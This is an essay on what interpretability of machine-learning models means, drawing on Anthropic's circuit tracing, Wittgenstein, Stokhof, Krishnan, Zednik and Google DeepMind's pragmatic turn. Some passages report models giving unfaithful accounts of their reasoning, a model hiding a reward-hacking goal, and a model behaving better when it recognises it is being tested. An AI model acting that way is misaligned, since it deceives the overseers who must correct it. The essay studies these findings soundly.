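In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) show how much of this researchers can achieve in practice. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model released in October 2024 by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. One of their cases is how the model adds two-digit numbers.

Single units in a language model often serve several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a more interpretable replacement for part of the model. The replacement approximately reproduces that part's activity using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. The researchers labelled features by looking at the text that activates them. For a given prompt, they traced how the active features influenced one another and the answer, removed the weak influences, and grouped similar features by hand. The resulting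 diagram, called an attribution graph, is a hypothesis about how the original model produced its answer. They tested such hypotheses by changing the corresponding activity in the original model and observing the effects.

To find out what the addition features do, researchers used 10,000 prompts, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Some features responded to the approximate size of the numbers and others to their last digits.

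When the model adds 36 and 59, it follows two paths at the same time. On one, it combines something near 36 with something near 60 and gets something near 92. On the other, it uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The two results together give 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But when they traced the answer it had given in this conversation, they found the same kinds of features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. Its explanation is behaviourally faithful because it leads to the right answer, but it does not match the steps the researchers traced.

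The researchers also found the feature for "6 plus 9" active in text that contains no sums. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year. The answer is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume appeared. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. This is strong evidence that the model uses the feature to find last digits. It is also consistent with the school method, which starts with the last digits and would carry a 1 in both cases. The evidence that the model works differently comes from tracing the other path for approximate size.

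Models' accounts of themselves are sometimes right. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, describes a model writing out its steps for a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The researchers found features inside the model for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led there. The written reasoning alone would not have been enough to distinguish these cases.

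In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, and had penalised for mentioning them. They found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 test conversations, but for only one of the same questions when they removed the conversation format. The model was reluctant to reveal its goal when asked, so the internal evidence showed something that its own account left out.

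Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from these successes. Even those cases show only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, so each graph includes uninterpretable "error nodes" for the differences. The method also does not explain how the model selects the earlier words it draws information from, and researchers still do not know how it detects that a citation calls for addition. According to Anthropic, understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human work.

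The account of addition meets two of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four criteria: it is about the model itself, and it is falsifiable, since swapping the features might not have produced 1998. It does less well on the other two. The features belong to the replacement model, so it is uncertain how many of them exist in the original, and the error nodes are gaps in the causal chain. Each graph also explains only a single output, which Kästner and Crook find insufficient. One feature is reused in sums, tables and citations, which partly provides the general account they want.

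Work from 2026 addresses how to judge such results. Gauderis and colleagues argue that current mechanistic methods only approximate faithfulness, and that methods should build it in as a requirement. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims along five dimensions. They list instability across random seeds as one failure of sparse autoencoders, which also break a network's activity into features. Retraining an autoencoder from a different random start can give different features. Barez and colleagues also treat models' interpretations of themselves as a separate research programme and discuss how to validate what the models report.

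### What counts as an explanation, a representation and a level

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, support the search for mechanisms but think that researchers often describe it badly.

They first object to contrasting mechanistic research with the study of behaviour. A part of a network explains something only if researchers can show what it contributes to the system's behaviour. Behaviour can also suggest what the mechanism is. If the bank published its scores, anyone could notice that they stop at 10 and suspect a cap, without seeing the weights. The criticism is fair to how some researchers talk, but it applies less to their work. Lindsey and colleagues regard the effects on the model's outputs as their most important evidence, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much research already combines the two.

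Another criticism is that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network and for what it represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. In the loan network, unit one is a vehicle and the applicant's surplus is its content. Finding out which contents a model represents is a different task from finding out where and how it represents them, and treating them as one task causes confusion.

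A dispute about lie detection shows why it also matters what counts as a representation. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to tell from a language model's internal activity whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such classifiers often rely on features that merely accompany truth in the training examples, and so may fail on other statements. They also argued that an internal state is not a belief unless the system uses it. Partly in response, Marks and Tegmark built new sets of statements and altered the activity that their own classifiers had picked out. The models then treated false statements as true, and true ones as false. This answered much of the objection about use, but showing that a model has beliefs takes more than that. Herrmann and Levinstein now hold that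 an internal state can be a belief to a greater or lesser degree.

The deepest disagreement is over whether there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Researchers sometimes imply that there is when they speak of carving a network "at its joints". Williams and colleagues reply that biology has no privileged level of description. A neuron's firing is a single step in one mechanism and the result of another, made of ion channels, and neither is more real. They conclude that we should judge a division of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, not by whether it mirrors the network's "real" structure. This conflicts with the claim that every network has a unique, fundamental explanation for researchers to uncover.

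A month earlier, Ayonrinde and Jaburi had already conceded part of this. They hold that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purposes, and they agree with Dmitry Vaintrob that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". They also point out that methods bring in their own assumptions. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that only a few features are active at a time. Gauderis and colleagues likewise let the user decide how much error to accept.

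But once a researcher has chosen a level, some accounts at that level are still better than others. The two-path account of addition and the school method both describe how the model handles digits and sizes, and the traced features favour the first, whatever the researcher wants to use it for. Williams and colleagues can accept this, because an account with the wrong steps will eventually mislead someone who tries to change the model. The remaining dispute is whether two accounts at the same level and with the same precision could both pass every test.

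## The view, drawn from Wittgenstein, that a concept's uses cannot be listed in advance

Barbiero and colleagues list the conditions a model must meet to be interpretable, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi list the marks of a mechanistic explanation. On a view drawn from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, such lists can be useful, but none can cover every case in which people will use the word.

This view extends to "interpretable" what Wittgenstein wrote about ordinary words such as "game" and "chair". *Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein, 1953) makes three separate claims. First, to find out how a word works, one has to look at how people use it. Second, rules do not settle what to say in every possible case. Third, a word without a sharp boundary can still be useful, and people can give it one when they need to.

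### Finding out how a word works

In remark 340, discussing the word "think", Wittgenstein writes that "one cannot guess how a word functions". Because "think" is a verb like "eat", people suppose it names a process, and when they find no bodily process they imagine an "incorporeal" one. Earlier in the book he compares words to the handles in a locomotive's cabin. The handles look alike because the driver has to grip them all, but one opens a valve gradually and another is a switch with two positions.

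"Interpretable" is used less uniformly than its resemblance to "soluble" might suggest. A chemist can find out whether salt is soluble by dropping some in water, and the answer is the same whoever asks. FICO used "interpretable" to justify choosing a linear model, while Zhang and colleagues apply it to operating-system code that nobody could hold in mind.

Looking at a word's use may also reveal a strict rule. Mathematicians use "prime number" according to a definition that determines whether any given whole number is prime. Remark 340 is therefore advice about method and does not by itself support the claim that nobody can list a word's uses in advance.

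### Cases that the rules do not cover

Remark 80 gives that claim more support. Someone sees a chair and goes to fetch it, but it disappears. He thinks it must have been an illusion. A moment later the chair is back and he can touch it, so perhaps the disappearance was the illusion. Then it seems to disappear again. Wittgenstein asks whether we have rules ready for deciding if such a thing is a chair. We have none, and we have never missed them. He thinks it would be absurd to conclude that "chair" has no real meaning.

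We could try to fill the gaps by adding rules, but in remark 84 Wittgenstein gives a reason to doubt that we would ever finish. We can imagine a doubt about how to apply each new rule, and if another rule removes that doubt, we can imagine doubts about that rule too. He adds that being able to imagine a doubt does not mean we are in doubt. A man could always wonder whether an abyss had opened behind his front door, but the rest of us walk out without wondering. In normal cases we know what to say, and we become less sure as cases become stranger.

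In remark 23, Wittgenstein also writes that the many kinds of use of words and sentences are not "fixed, given once for all", since new ones appear and people forget old ones.

Together these remarks come close to the claim that nobody can list a word's uses in advance, but they concern words as people ordinarily use them. Wittgenstein also says that he can use "number" for a rigidly limited concept if he wants to. A mathematician who defines "interpretable" for a theorem is setting a limit of the kind Wittgenstein explicitly allows.

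### Drawing a boundary for a purpose

The logician Gottlob Frege compared a concept to an area, and said that an area with vague boundaries is not an area. Wittgenstein answers with the example of someone in a city square who points and says "Stand roughly there". The speaker draws no line, yet the other person knows where to go. People explain the word "game" in much the same way, by describing some games and adding that similar things are games too. Nobody has drawn a boundary around the concept, so they are not hiding a more exact definition or failing to know one.

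Anyone can draw a boundary around a concept for a special purpose, but people can use the concept without one. They measured distances in paces before anyone fixed the pace at 75 centimetres, and the definition only made the unit more exact. How much exactness is needed depends on the goal. A joiner, for example, does not need the width of a table to a thousandth of an inch.

A bank could therefore decide to call a model interpretable if a new clerk can work out any of its decisions in five minutes, but it would be wrong to claim that the word had always meant this. Wittgenstein compares such a definition to a sharp drawing of a blurred picture. If the picture shows a blurred red rectangle, several slightly different sharp rectangles would be equally fair copies. If all the colours run into one another, a circle or a heart would do as well as a rectangle. He thinks that people who look for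 definitions in ethics and aesthetics are in this second position.

"Interpretable" seems closer to the blurred rectangle, because few researchers would accept a definition that excluded the loan network and admitted a file of 62 million unexplained weights. But the blur is wide, since Linux counts as interpretable under only one of the definitions given by Zhang and colleagues and by Gambhir and colleagues.

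The text supports this claim more directly than the other two, and the claim limits what we can conclude from them. Wittgenstein does not say that a word such as "game" cannot be defined. Kevin Murphy's prediction that interpretability will never have a universal definition goes further than Wittgenstein's remarks.

### Vagueness, ambiguity, family resemblance and open texture

A word can lack a fixed set of uses for several different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

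A word is ambiguous if it has two or more separate meanings, as "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. "Interpretable" is ambiguous in at least the way Lipton noticed, since some people use it for transparency and others for post-hoc explanation. A human loan officer who gives clear reasons for a refusal is interpretable only in the second sense, so people who disagree about whether she is interpretable can settle it by saying which meaning they have in mind.

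A word is vague if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Choosing one meaning for the word does not remove them. Suppose everyone agrees that "interpretable" means simulatable in a reasonable time. The loan network takes under a minute, so it clearly qualifies. If another model takes 40 minutes with pencil and paper, we may still not know whether to call it interpretable, even though we know exactly how long it takes. We could settle the question by stipulating a time limit, but not by measuring further.

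Wittgenstein uses the term "family resemblance" for a pattern of overlapping similarities, such as the one among board games, card games and ball games. Many games involve competition, but patience does not, and a child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses, as players of many other games do. Members of a family likewise resemble one another, some in build and others in gait or eye colour. He also compares such a concept to a thread, which is strong because its fibres overlap, although no fibre runs its whole length.

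The things researchers call interpretable overlap like this. The loan network's formula is short even when its inputs have the meaningless labels x and y, and that is enough for Gambhir and colleagues to call it interpretable. With the labels restored, the formula also uses familiar terms. The source code of Linux uses terms programmers know but is enormously long. Steerling-8B, the language model built around concepts, has thousands of parts with names people understand but no explicit rules like those of Linux. It has almost nothing in common with the unlabelled formula.

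Someone could reply that people can make sense of something about all four. Wittgenstein considers a similar claim, that all tools serve to modify something. A hammer modifies the position of a nail, but a ruler would have to modify "our knowledge of a thing's length". We learn nothing about tools by stretching the claim to cover all of them.

Still, the case for family resemblance is weaker for "interpretable" than for "game". A single speaker will call both chess and patience games, whereas the judgements about the formula, Linux and Steerling-8B come from different authors with different definitions. Some of the variety may therefore be ambiguity. To tell ambiguity from family resemblance, someone would have to find out whether individual researchers naturally apply the word across the whole range of cases.

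The philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who had worked with Wittgenstein in Vienna, introduced the term "open texture" in the 1940s. A word has open texture if a new kind of case could arise that its present use doesn't settle. Waismann imagined an animal that looked and behaved like a cat but then grew to a gigantic size. Even if "cat" has hardly any borderline cases among the animals we meet, we would not know what to call this one. Open texture is therefore different from vagueness and harder to remove, because people can write a rule for the borderline cases they know about but not for a case that nobody has thought of.

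Recent work has supplied such a case for "interpretable". In the experiment by Mehta and colleagues, an AI model rebuilt small networks from short written descriptions. Suppose such descriptions worked as well between AI models for a much larger network, but no person could follow them. The network would not be interpretable under Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 definition, which requires terms understandable "to a human". Zhong's definition refers to an observer, which might include an AI model. People had little reason to choose between these definitions before programs could read one another's descriptions, and ordinary usage doesn't settle the question.

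### What an explanation has to do

In remark 87 Wittgenstein discusses a person who explains that by "Moses" he means the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt. A listener could ask what he means by "Egypt" or "the Israelites", and then ask about the words in the answer, down to words like "red" and "sweet". If every explanation needed another to support it, nobody could finish explaining a word.

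Wittgenstein answers that an explanation serves "to remove or to avert a misunderstanding" that would occur without it, not every misunderstanding that someone can imagine. Similarly, he says that a signpost is in order if it serves its purpose in normal circumstances, even though a perverse traveller could read it as pointing the opposite way.

This suggests that the bank's letter succeeds if it clears up the applicant's misunderstanding. The applicant who earns 42 and owes 35 may think that the bank refused her because her income is too low. Telling her that "income must exceed debt by at least 10" corrects this. She could still ask why the number is 10 or how the network does the subtraction, but the letter can succeed without answering these questions. The clerk's arithmetic is more detailed but may leave her just as convinced that she needs a better-paid job.

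By this standard, whether the letter succeeds depends partly on what its readers would otherwise believe. If many applicants leave out their mortgages when they add up their debts, the sentence will mislead them unless the bank adds a few words about mortgages. A bank could check for such misunderstandings by asking a sample of refused applicants what they plan to do next. Truth also matters by this standard, because a letter that replaces one false belief with another has not removed the misunderstanding.

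Wittgenstein's remark is about explanations of what words mean, so applying this standard to explanations of why a network does something extends it. The standard fits the applicant's case well because there is a likely mistake for the explanation to correct. It fits the work of Lindsey and colleagues less well, since someone who asks how a language model adds 36 and 59 may have no belief about it. Elsewhere in the book, Wittgenstein says philosophers should give up explanation and only describe, which is another reason not to read remark 87 as a theory of scientific explanation.

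*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2026) also applies Wittgenstein's ideas to black-box algorithms, and recommends speaking of interpretability rather than explainability. Its main reason is that people never have complete and unambiguous access to the information. Remark 87 counts against this reason, because an explanation that only has to remove a likely misunderstanding does not need complete information.

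### Understanding as being able to go on

Wittgenstein's best-known discussion of understanding begins with a pupil who is learning to write the natural numbers. The teacher may guide his hand at first, but the teaching succeeds only if the pupil then continues by himself. He might write digits at random or make a systematic mistake, such as 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, and there is no sharp line between the two kinds of error. Suppose he gets 0 to 9 right and then carries on correctly through the tens. Wittgenstein says we cannot state how far he must get before the teacher can say that he has mastered the system.

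Wittgenstein uses a second example to test the idea that understanding is a state of mind behind the pupil's writing, and that writing out the numbers only applies it. One person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another watches and suddenly says "Now I can go on!" The second person might have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, which gives these numbers when n is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. He might also have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, recognised the series, or just carried on writing with no particular thought.

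None of these events can be the understanding. The formula, for example, could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. Wittgenstein concludes that the person is right to say "Now I understand" because of the circumstances, such as having learned algebra and used similar formulas before. The words are more like a signal than a report on a mental state, and other people judge whether he used them correctly by what he does next.

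This is why philosophers credit Wittgenstein with the idea that understanding is an ability. Wittgenstein himself says, more cautiously, that the grammar of "knows", meaning the way we use the word, is closely related to that of "can", "is able to" and "understands". He also distinguishes having an ability from performing on every occasion. If the person says he can go on and then gets stuck, we sometimes say he was wrong. But if something unforeseen interrupted him, we may say he could have gone on when he spoke.

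A broker who has seen five of the bank's decisions might say "Now I see how they decide". She may have thought of the formula, or she may just start predicting. Either way, we check whether she is right by asking her to predict the decisions on more applicants. If she gets a hundred varied cases right, we will say that she understands, although understanding doesn't begin at any particular number of cases. We could still be wrong; Wittgenstein, for example, imagines a pupil who adds 2 correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012.

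Alison Hills also ties understanding to abilities, but lists six of them. Wittgenstein gives a reason to expect such lists to be incomplete. "I can walk" might mean that I have time, or that my legs are strong enough again after an illness. He warns against assuming there is a complete set of conditions behind every use. Similarly, an applicant who says she understands the loan network may mean that she knows what to change, while an engineer may mean that she could repair it.

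### Two chapters on black boxes

A teacher does not examine a pupil's brain to find out whether he understands numbers. This might suggest that we can also use machines without understanding their inner workings. Two chapters in *Wittgenstein and Artificial Intelligence*, a two-volume collection published in 2024, reach very different conclusions about this.

In *Practice Makes Human*, Pelland, Trächtler and Love (2025) argue that people cannot understand black-box systems. During training, a change to one parameter can affect millions of other values, and after a few rounds the function the machine computes is "essentially unknowable to humans". They distinguish this from commercial secrecy, where the company may know how its product works, and from a very large decision tree, which nobody can take in at a glance but whose steps are each easy to inspect. They consider the problem serious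 because people rely on black-box systems for high-stakes decisions.

The comparison with the tree needs more support. Each step in a neural network is also easy to inspect, since it is simple arithmetic. A tree's steps are usually easier to understand because they mean something, as in "Is the debt above 30?" Parts of a network sometimes mean something too, as in the curve-detecting circuit that Chris Olah and colleagues copied by hand. That circuit is only a small part of one network, and most of what large networks do remains unexplained. But the researchers' success in copying it is evidence against the claim that interdependence alone makes a trained function unknowable.

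Ground (2025), in *Black Boxes, Beetles and Beasts*, agrees that some explanations of a system's decisions are unavailable. Suppose a company refuses someone a credit card and says its system found that she met criteria A, B and C. This can be true of an old-fashioned program with explicit rules, because some variable in the program stands for a fact about her, and a person could in principle follow the same steps of reasoning. Ground holds that such an answer is false for convolutional networks, the kind used on mammograms. Engineers can describe the weights and the training method, but for some senses of "why" there is no answer to give. Ground nevertheless offers reasons to think Wittgensteinians should be "intensely relaxed" about these systems.

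This division is not the same as the one between neural networks and other programs. The loan network is a neural network, but unit one stands for the applicant's surplus, and anyone can follow how the network reaches its output. We have to study a particular network to find out whether it can support an answer in terms of criteria A, B and C.

The two chapters disagree less than they first seem to, because someone can be untroubled by a philosophical puzzle and still worry about a practical problem. If some "why" questions about a network have no answer, philosophers are not missing a hidden fact, but a refused customer may still be unable to find out what to change.

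The comparison with the pupil is also limited, because a good record is weaker evidence about a network than about a pupil, which gives us more reason to look inside the network. A teacher who has seen a pupil write a hundred numbers correctly can be confident about the next hundred because people who get that far nearly always continue in the same way. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, points out that our ways of checking one another depend on knowing human nature and do not carry over to AI systems. For example, CLIP did well on ordinary tests but misclassified an apple because it had a paper label stuck to it, a mistake no one would expect from a person who could recognise apples.

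### Travelling concepts

Stokhof develops Wittgenstein's ideas into an account of travelling concepts, which people use in several practices, such as science, law, teaching and everyday conversation. A travelling concept takes on slightly different features in each practice to suit what people need it for, but it remains recognisable as the same concept.

"Explanation" is one of Stokhof's examples. Someone might explain why a friend is angry, explain the results of an experiment or explain calculus to a class. A good explanation of the anger might mention a careless remark, and it need not cite a law of nature. In Stokhof's view, the concept has different uses that fit what matters in a particular context, and none of them, including the scientist's, is the real one.

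The same goes for "understanding". Stokhof observes that the word is gradable, since people can understand something completely, somewhat or not at all. It is also relative to a comparison class, as "tall" is, so the standard depends on the person and the task. A 12-year-old can be tall for her age but not for a basketball player, and a student can understand calculus well for a high-school pupil but not well enough to work as an engineer.

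Understanding is also connected to other abilities. Stokhof's watch reminds its owner to stand up every hour, even when the owner is ill and should be resting. The watch responds to the time but cannot adjust its response to the situation, so it does not understand. Tests that use only words are indirect measures of wider abilities. If a pupil can pick out Pythagoras's theorem from a list but cannot use it in a calculation, we do not say that she understands it.

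This account differs from two common approaches in philosophy. Conceptual analysts try to state exactly what a concept such as understanding already involves. Conceptual engineers judge some concepts to be better than others, often on moral or political grounds, and try to design replacements. Stokhof thinks both assume there is a correct concept to discover or build. The account is closer to Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, but it adds that a concept's uses differ because people use it in different practices. People can still choose to fix a meaning when they need one, for example in a scientific theory or a contract, but the concept itself does not require them to.

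Stokhof applies the account to whether AI systems understand language, and declines to give a yes-or-no answer. He argues that chatbots without bodies do not understand language as people do, and that using the word "understand" for them anyway splits the concept. If AI systems come to take part in important human practices, the concept may come closer to applying to them.

The account extends easily to the separate question of whether people understand AI systems. When the bank's customer-service team asks for an explanation of a refusal, it wants a sentence that the applicant can act on. An auditor who suspects discrimination wants the rule for all applicants and evidence that the network follows it. An engineer who plans to delete unit two wants to know what the unit does to the scores. Erasmus and colleagues would say that all three want interpretations of one underlying explanation.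 For Stokhof, they use the word "explanation" in three different practices, and no use is more basic than the others.

The two descriptions lead to different advice. If one explanation underlies all the uses, a bank that has the full derivation has done most of the work and only has to translate it for each audience. But if the uses differ from the start, the bank should first find out what each person needs to do, and the derivation may not help. The applicant's case supports Stokhof, because one sentence that the bank could check against past decisions would give her all she needs. But the engineer's case supports Erasmus and colleagues, because nobody can say what unit two does to the scores without the formula.

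### Does the view allow any use at all?

If no use of "explanation" is the real one, it may seem that nobody can misuse the word. A bank could send an applicant a file of the model's weights, call it an explanation, and answer complaints by saying that banks use the word this way. Páez raises the related worry that "explanation" means nothing if it covers everything that helps people understand.

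Stokhof replies that the account is pluralist but not relativist. People can use a concept wrongly, and two things limit which uses are possible. One is nature, which includes the physical world and human bodies, needs and psychology. The other is that every practice has a purpose, and a use of a word that defeats that purpose has no place in the practice.

Both limits count against the file of weights. People cannot hold millions of numbers in mind, whatever a bank decides. Telling applicants why they were refused is meant, at least in part, to let them correct a mistake or improve their chances, and the file helps with neither.

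The philosopher Jerry Fodor once heard a young colleague say that it is up to us whether animals can hear, because "hear" is our word. Fodor thought this absurd, because the question is not about how we ought to treat animals. Stokhof agrees with the colleague but adds that we can decide badly.

Fodor's complaint has some force for "interpretable". We can choose whether to call the loan network interpretable, but our choice doesn't affect whether a given customer can predict its decisions. Wittgenstein himself allows people to say what they like "so long as it does not prevent you from seeing the facts". Stokhof can accept this too, since nature limits what people can do with a model whatever they call it. Calling a model interpretable is therefore safest when the speaker also says who can do what with it.

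The reply is weaker when people disagree about the point of a practice. Suppose a software company calls all its models interpretable because each comes with a colourful chart of important factors. The charts help to sell the software, so this use of the word works very well within the practice of selling. Stokhof could answer that buyers belong to the practice too, and that they rely on expectations from the word's other uses, such as that someone will be able to find errors in the model. That is a good answer if the buyers want to find errors. If they only want a chart to show to a regulator, buyer and seller agree about the point, and the loan applicants, who had no part in the sale, lose out.

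Anyone who criticises that use of the word has to argue that the applicants' purposes should count. Stokhof gives no general way to rank purposes, and refuses on principle to claim that kind of moral authority for philosophers.

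## The view that purposes should replace the definition

The last of the six views is that, wherever they can, people should replace the word "interpretable" with specific claims and test each one separately. If people who call a model interpretable should also say who can do what with it, the word may add nothing. A bank, for example, could say that its clerks can predict every decision, or that its network does not discriminate against women.

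### Interpretability as a means

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, challenges the widespread belief that machine learning has an important "black box problem". Like Lipton, Krishnan finds that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. Researchers often offer a technical feature, such as a short formula, as a formal definition of interpretability. Krishnan also concludes that we can't check such a definition, because we have no adequate account of the concept to compare it with.

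It is also unclear what people are supposed to understand. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, also titled *Against Interpretability*, lists three candidates: the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, and the reasons that justify it. The last two are easy to confuse. If we ask someone why they gave an answer and they describe their neurons firing, they have told us a cause but not a reason. Similarly, the clerk's arithmetic shows what caused the bank to refuse the applicant. To justify the refusal, the bank would need evidence that people with small surpluses often fail to repay.

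Krishnan then argues that people often want interpretability as a means to another end, such as justification or non-discrimination, which they may be able to achieve in other ways. Anyone who describes the problem as a lack of interpretability has mistaken one possible solution for the problem, which "artificially constrains the solution space". Krishnan therefore recommends discussing the ends directly where possible.

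The loan network shows how separate these purposes can be. Suppose a regulator suspects that the bank discriminates against women. She can read the whole formula and see that sex is not an input, but this doesn't rule out discrimination, because women with modest surpluses might repay more reliably than men with the same surpluses. She needs to compare how often the bank turns away women who would have repaid with how often it turns away men who would have repaid. This requires evidence about repayment rather than the weights, and she could run the same test on a black box.

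Justified trust may not require interpretability either. Boge (2025), in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, cites Durán and Formanek's argument that extensive testing can be enough to justify relying on a model's outputs. The case of finding errors is more mixed, because tests at new hospitals could expose the covid-19 networks' weakness, but researchers used explanation tools to help identify its cause.

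The argument therefore works better for some purposes than for others. Krishnan accepts such a limit, writing that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

### Different people, different knowledge

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019) also starts from what people need, but still writes in terms of explanation. He builds on Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, which says that a system is opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". For Zednik, these are the things the person could cite to explain what the system does. They might be weights, larger patterns inside a network, or facts about the world, depending on who is asking.

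Zednik illustrates this with a bank's system for assessing loan risk, using a list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues:

| Role | Person | What that person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters the data | How to enter a date of birth, and which output to pass on |
| Executor | Employee who decides on the loan | That an output of 0.794 means high risk |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Which factors led to the decision |
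| Data-subject | Earlier customer whose records trained the system | Which personal data the system holds |
| Examiner | Regulator | Whether the system treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk |
| Creator | Engineer | Which internal variables connect inputs to outputs |

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished several questions about any system that processes information, and Zednik matches them to these roles. Operators mostly ask what the system does. Applicants, examiners and executors ask why it does it, which Zednik takes to be a question about the environment. In a well-known and probably untrue story, a network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather, because all the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on a sunny day. Explaining why it gave its answers requires connecting its behaviour to sunshine and clouds. Only some of these people need to look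 inside the system, such as engineers, who also ask how it works because they may have to change it.

The table is useful to anyone who has to write an explanation, but it also supports Krishnan's view. By Zednik's standard, a teller who learns the right date format has made the system more transparent to herself, though most people would say she has learned to use it. Once we have said who has learned what, it makes little difference whether we call the result transparency.

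### Immediate and final aims

Boge asks why anyone wants such knowledge, and borrows the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. The proximate cause of a warbler flying south on a particular day is the arrival of cold air, while the ultimate causes include the lack of food in winter. Boge argues that, similarly, the proximate aim of explaining a model is always to give somebody an account of some aspect of it, but the ultimate aim may have nothing to do with explanation.

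One of Boge's cases comes from a conference whose organisers asked the audience to choose between a human and a robot surgeon for a cancer operation. Patients had a 15 per cent chance of dying with the human and a 2 per cent chance with the robot, but nobody knew how the robot worked. All but one audience member chose the human. Explaining the robot might persuade patients to accept it, and the ultimate aim would be to save lives with their consent. Consent matters here because a reassuring but false story about the robot might save just as many lives.

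In another case, an automated hiring system ranks an applicant last, perhaps because she is a Black woman. If an explanation tool shows this to a staff member who rejects her anyway, we can hold that person responsible. The ultimate aim here is to establish who is accountable. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similar approach to healthcare, treating opacity as a problem insofar as it could stop models from working on new patients or clinicians from making good decisions with them.

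Boge thinks the ultimate aim depends on the setting more than on the individual. This fits surgery, where the patient and the hospital both want the patient to live. It fits lending less well, since the bank wants to avoid bad debts, the applicant wants a loan, and the regulator wants to prevent discrimination.

Science is a different kind of exception. Boge argues that the ultimate aim there is to understand the phenomena rather than the model. For example, physicists can use explanation tools to find which variables a successful network relies on, then build a separate model that matches and explains the network's predictions.

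### A test of usefulness

Researchers who study the insides of networks have recently made a similar demand of their own field. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue for judging interpretability research partly by what it allows someone to do. They call a finding "actionable" if it guides a decision that people would not have made without the finding, and if the decision's goal lies outside interpretability research.

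They rate findings on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how well the researchers have shown that the action works.

Suppose an engineer at the bank discovers that unit two never changes a decision and proposes deleting it to save computing time. The proposal is concrete, and she can validate it by checking that the network makes the same decisions on past applications without the unit. Orgad and colleagues also ask whether a change leaves unrelated behaviour alone. Deleting the unit raises some scores, so it would fail this test if another department used the scores to set interest rates.

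The hardest requirement is that a new method must beat simpler methods, called baselines. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". They want comparisons with prompting (changing a model's instructions) and fine-tuning (training it further). In the bank's case, a colleague who knew nothing about unit two might train a one-unit network to copy the bank's decisions. If that took less effort and worked as well, the engineer's discovery would be true but would not have helped the bank.

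Many interpretability methods fail such comparisons. Orgad and colleagues report that in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

The measures depend on the audience. For a doctor who uses a model, researchers should test whether explanations improve the doctor's decisions, which usually takes experiments with people. For a regulator, they should ask whether a method makes audits feasible, or makes controlling a risk cheaper than halting the model's use. Orgad and colleagues do not expect all research to have immediate uses, and they credit exploratory work with preparing the way for later applications.

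### The change of course at Google DeepMind

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives disappointing results as one reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they reproduced a network's activity with few active features. The scores improved, but the researchers could not tell what better scores would enable them to do.

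They learned more by testing the method on tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few of these features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, but this was mostly false. The method also did poorly at unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a model. The autoencoders were still good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a person. The team kept them for that purpose but gave them a lower priority.

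Google DeepMind now recommends that researchers choose a "proxy task", a test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal, and try the simplest methods first. For this team, the larger goal is making advanced AI safe. Nanda (2025), in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, argued for this approach with a case from Anthropic. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fallen to zero, but mainly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with that recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The best version of the pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

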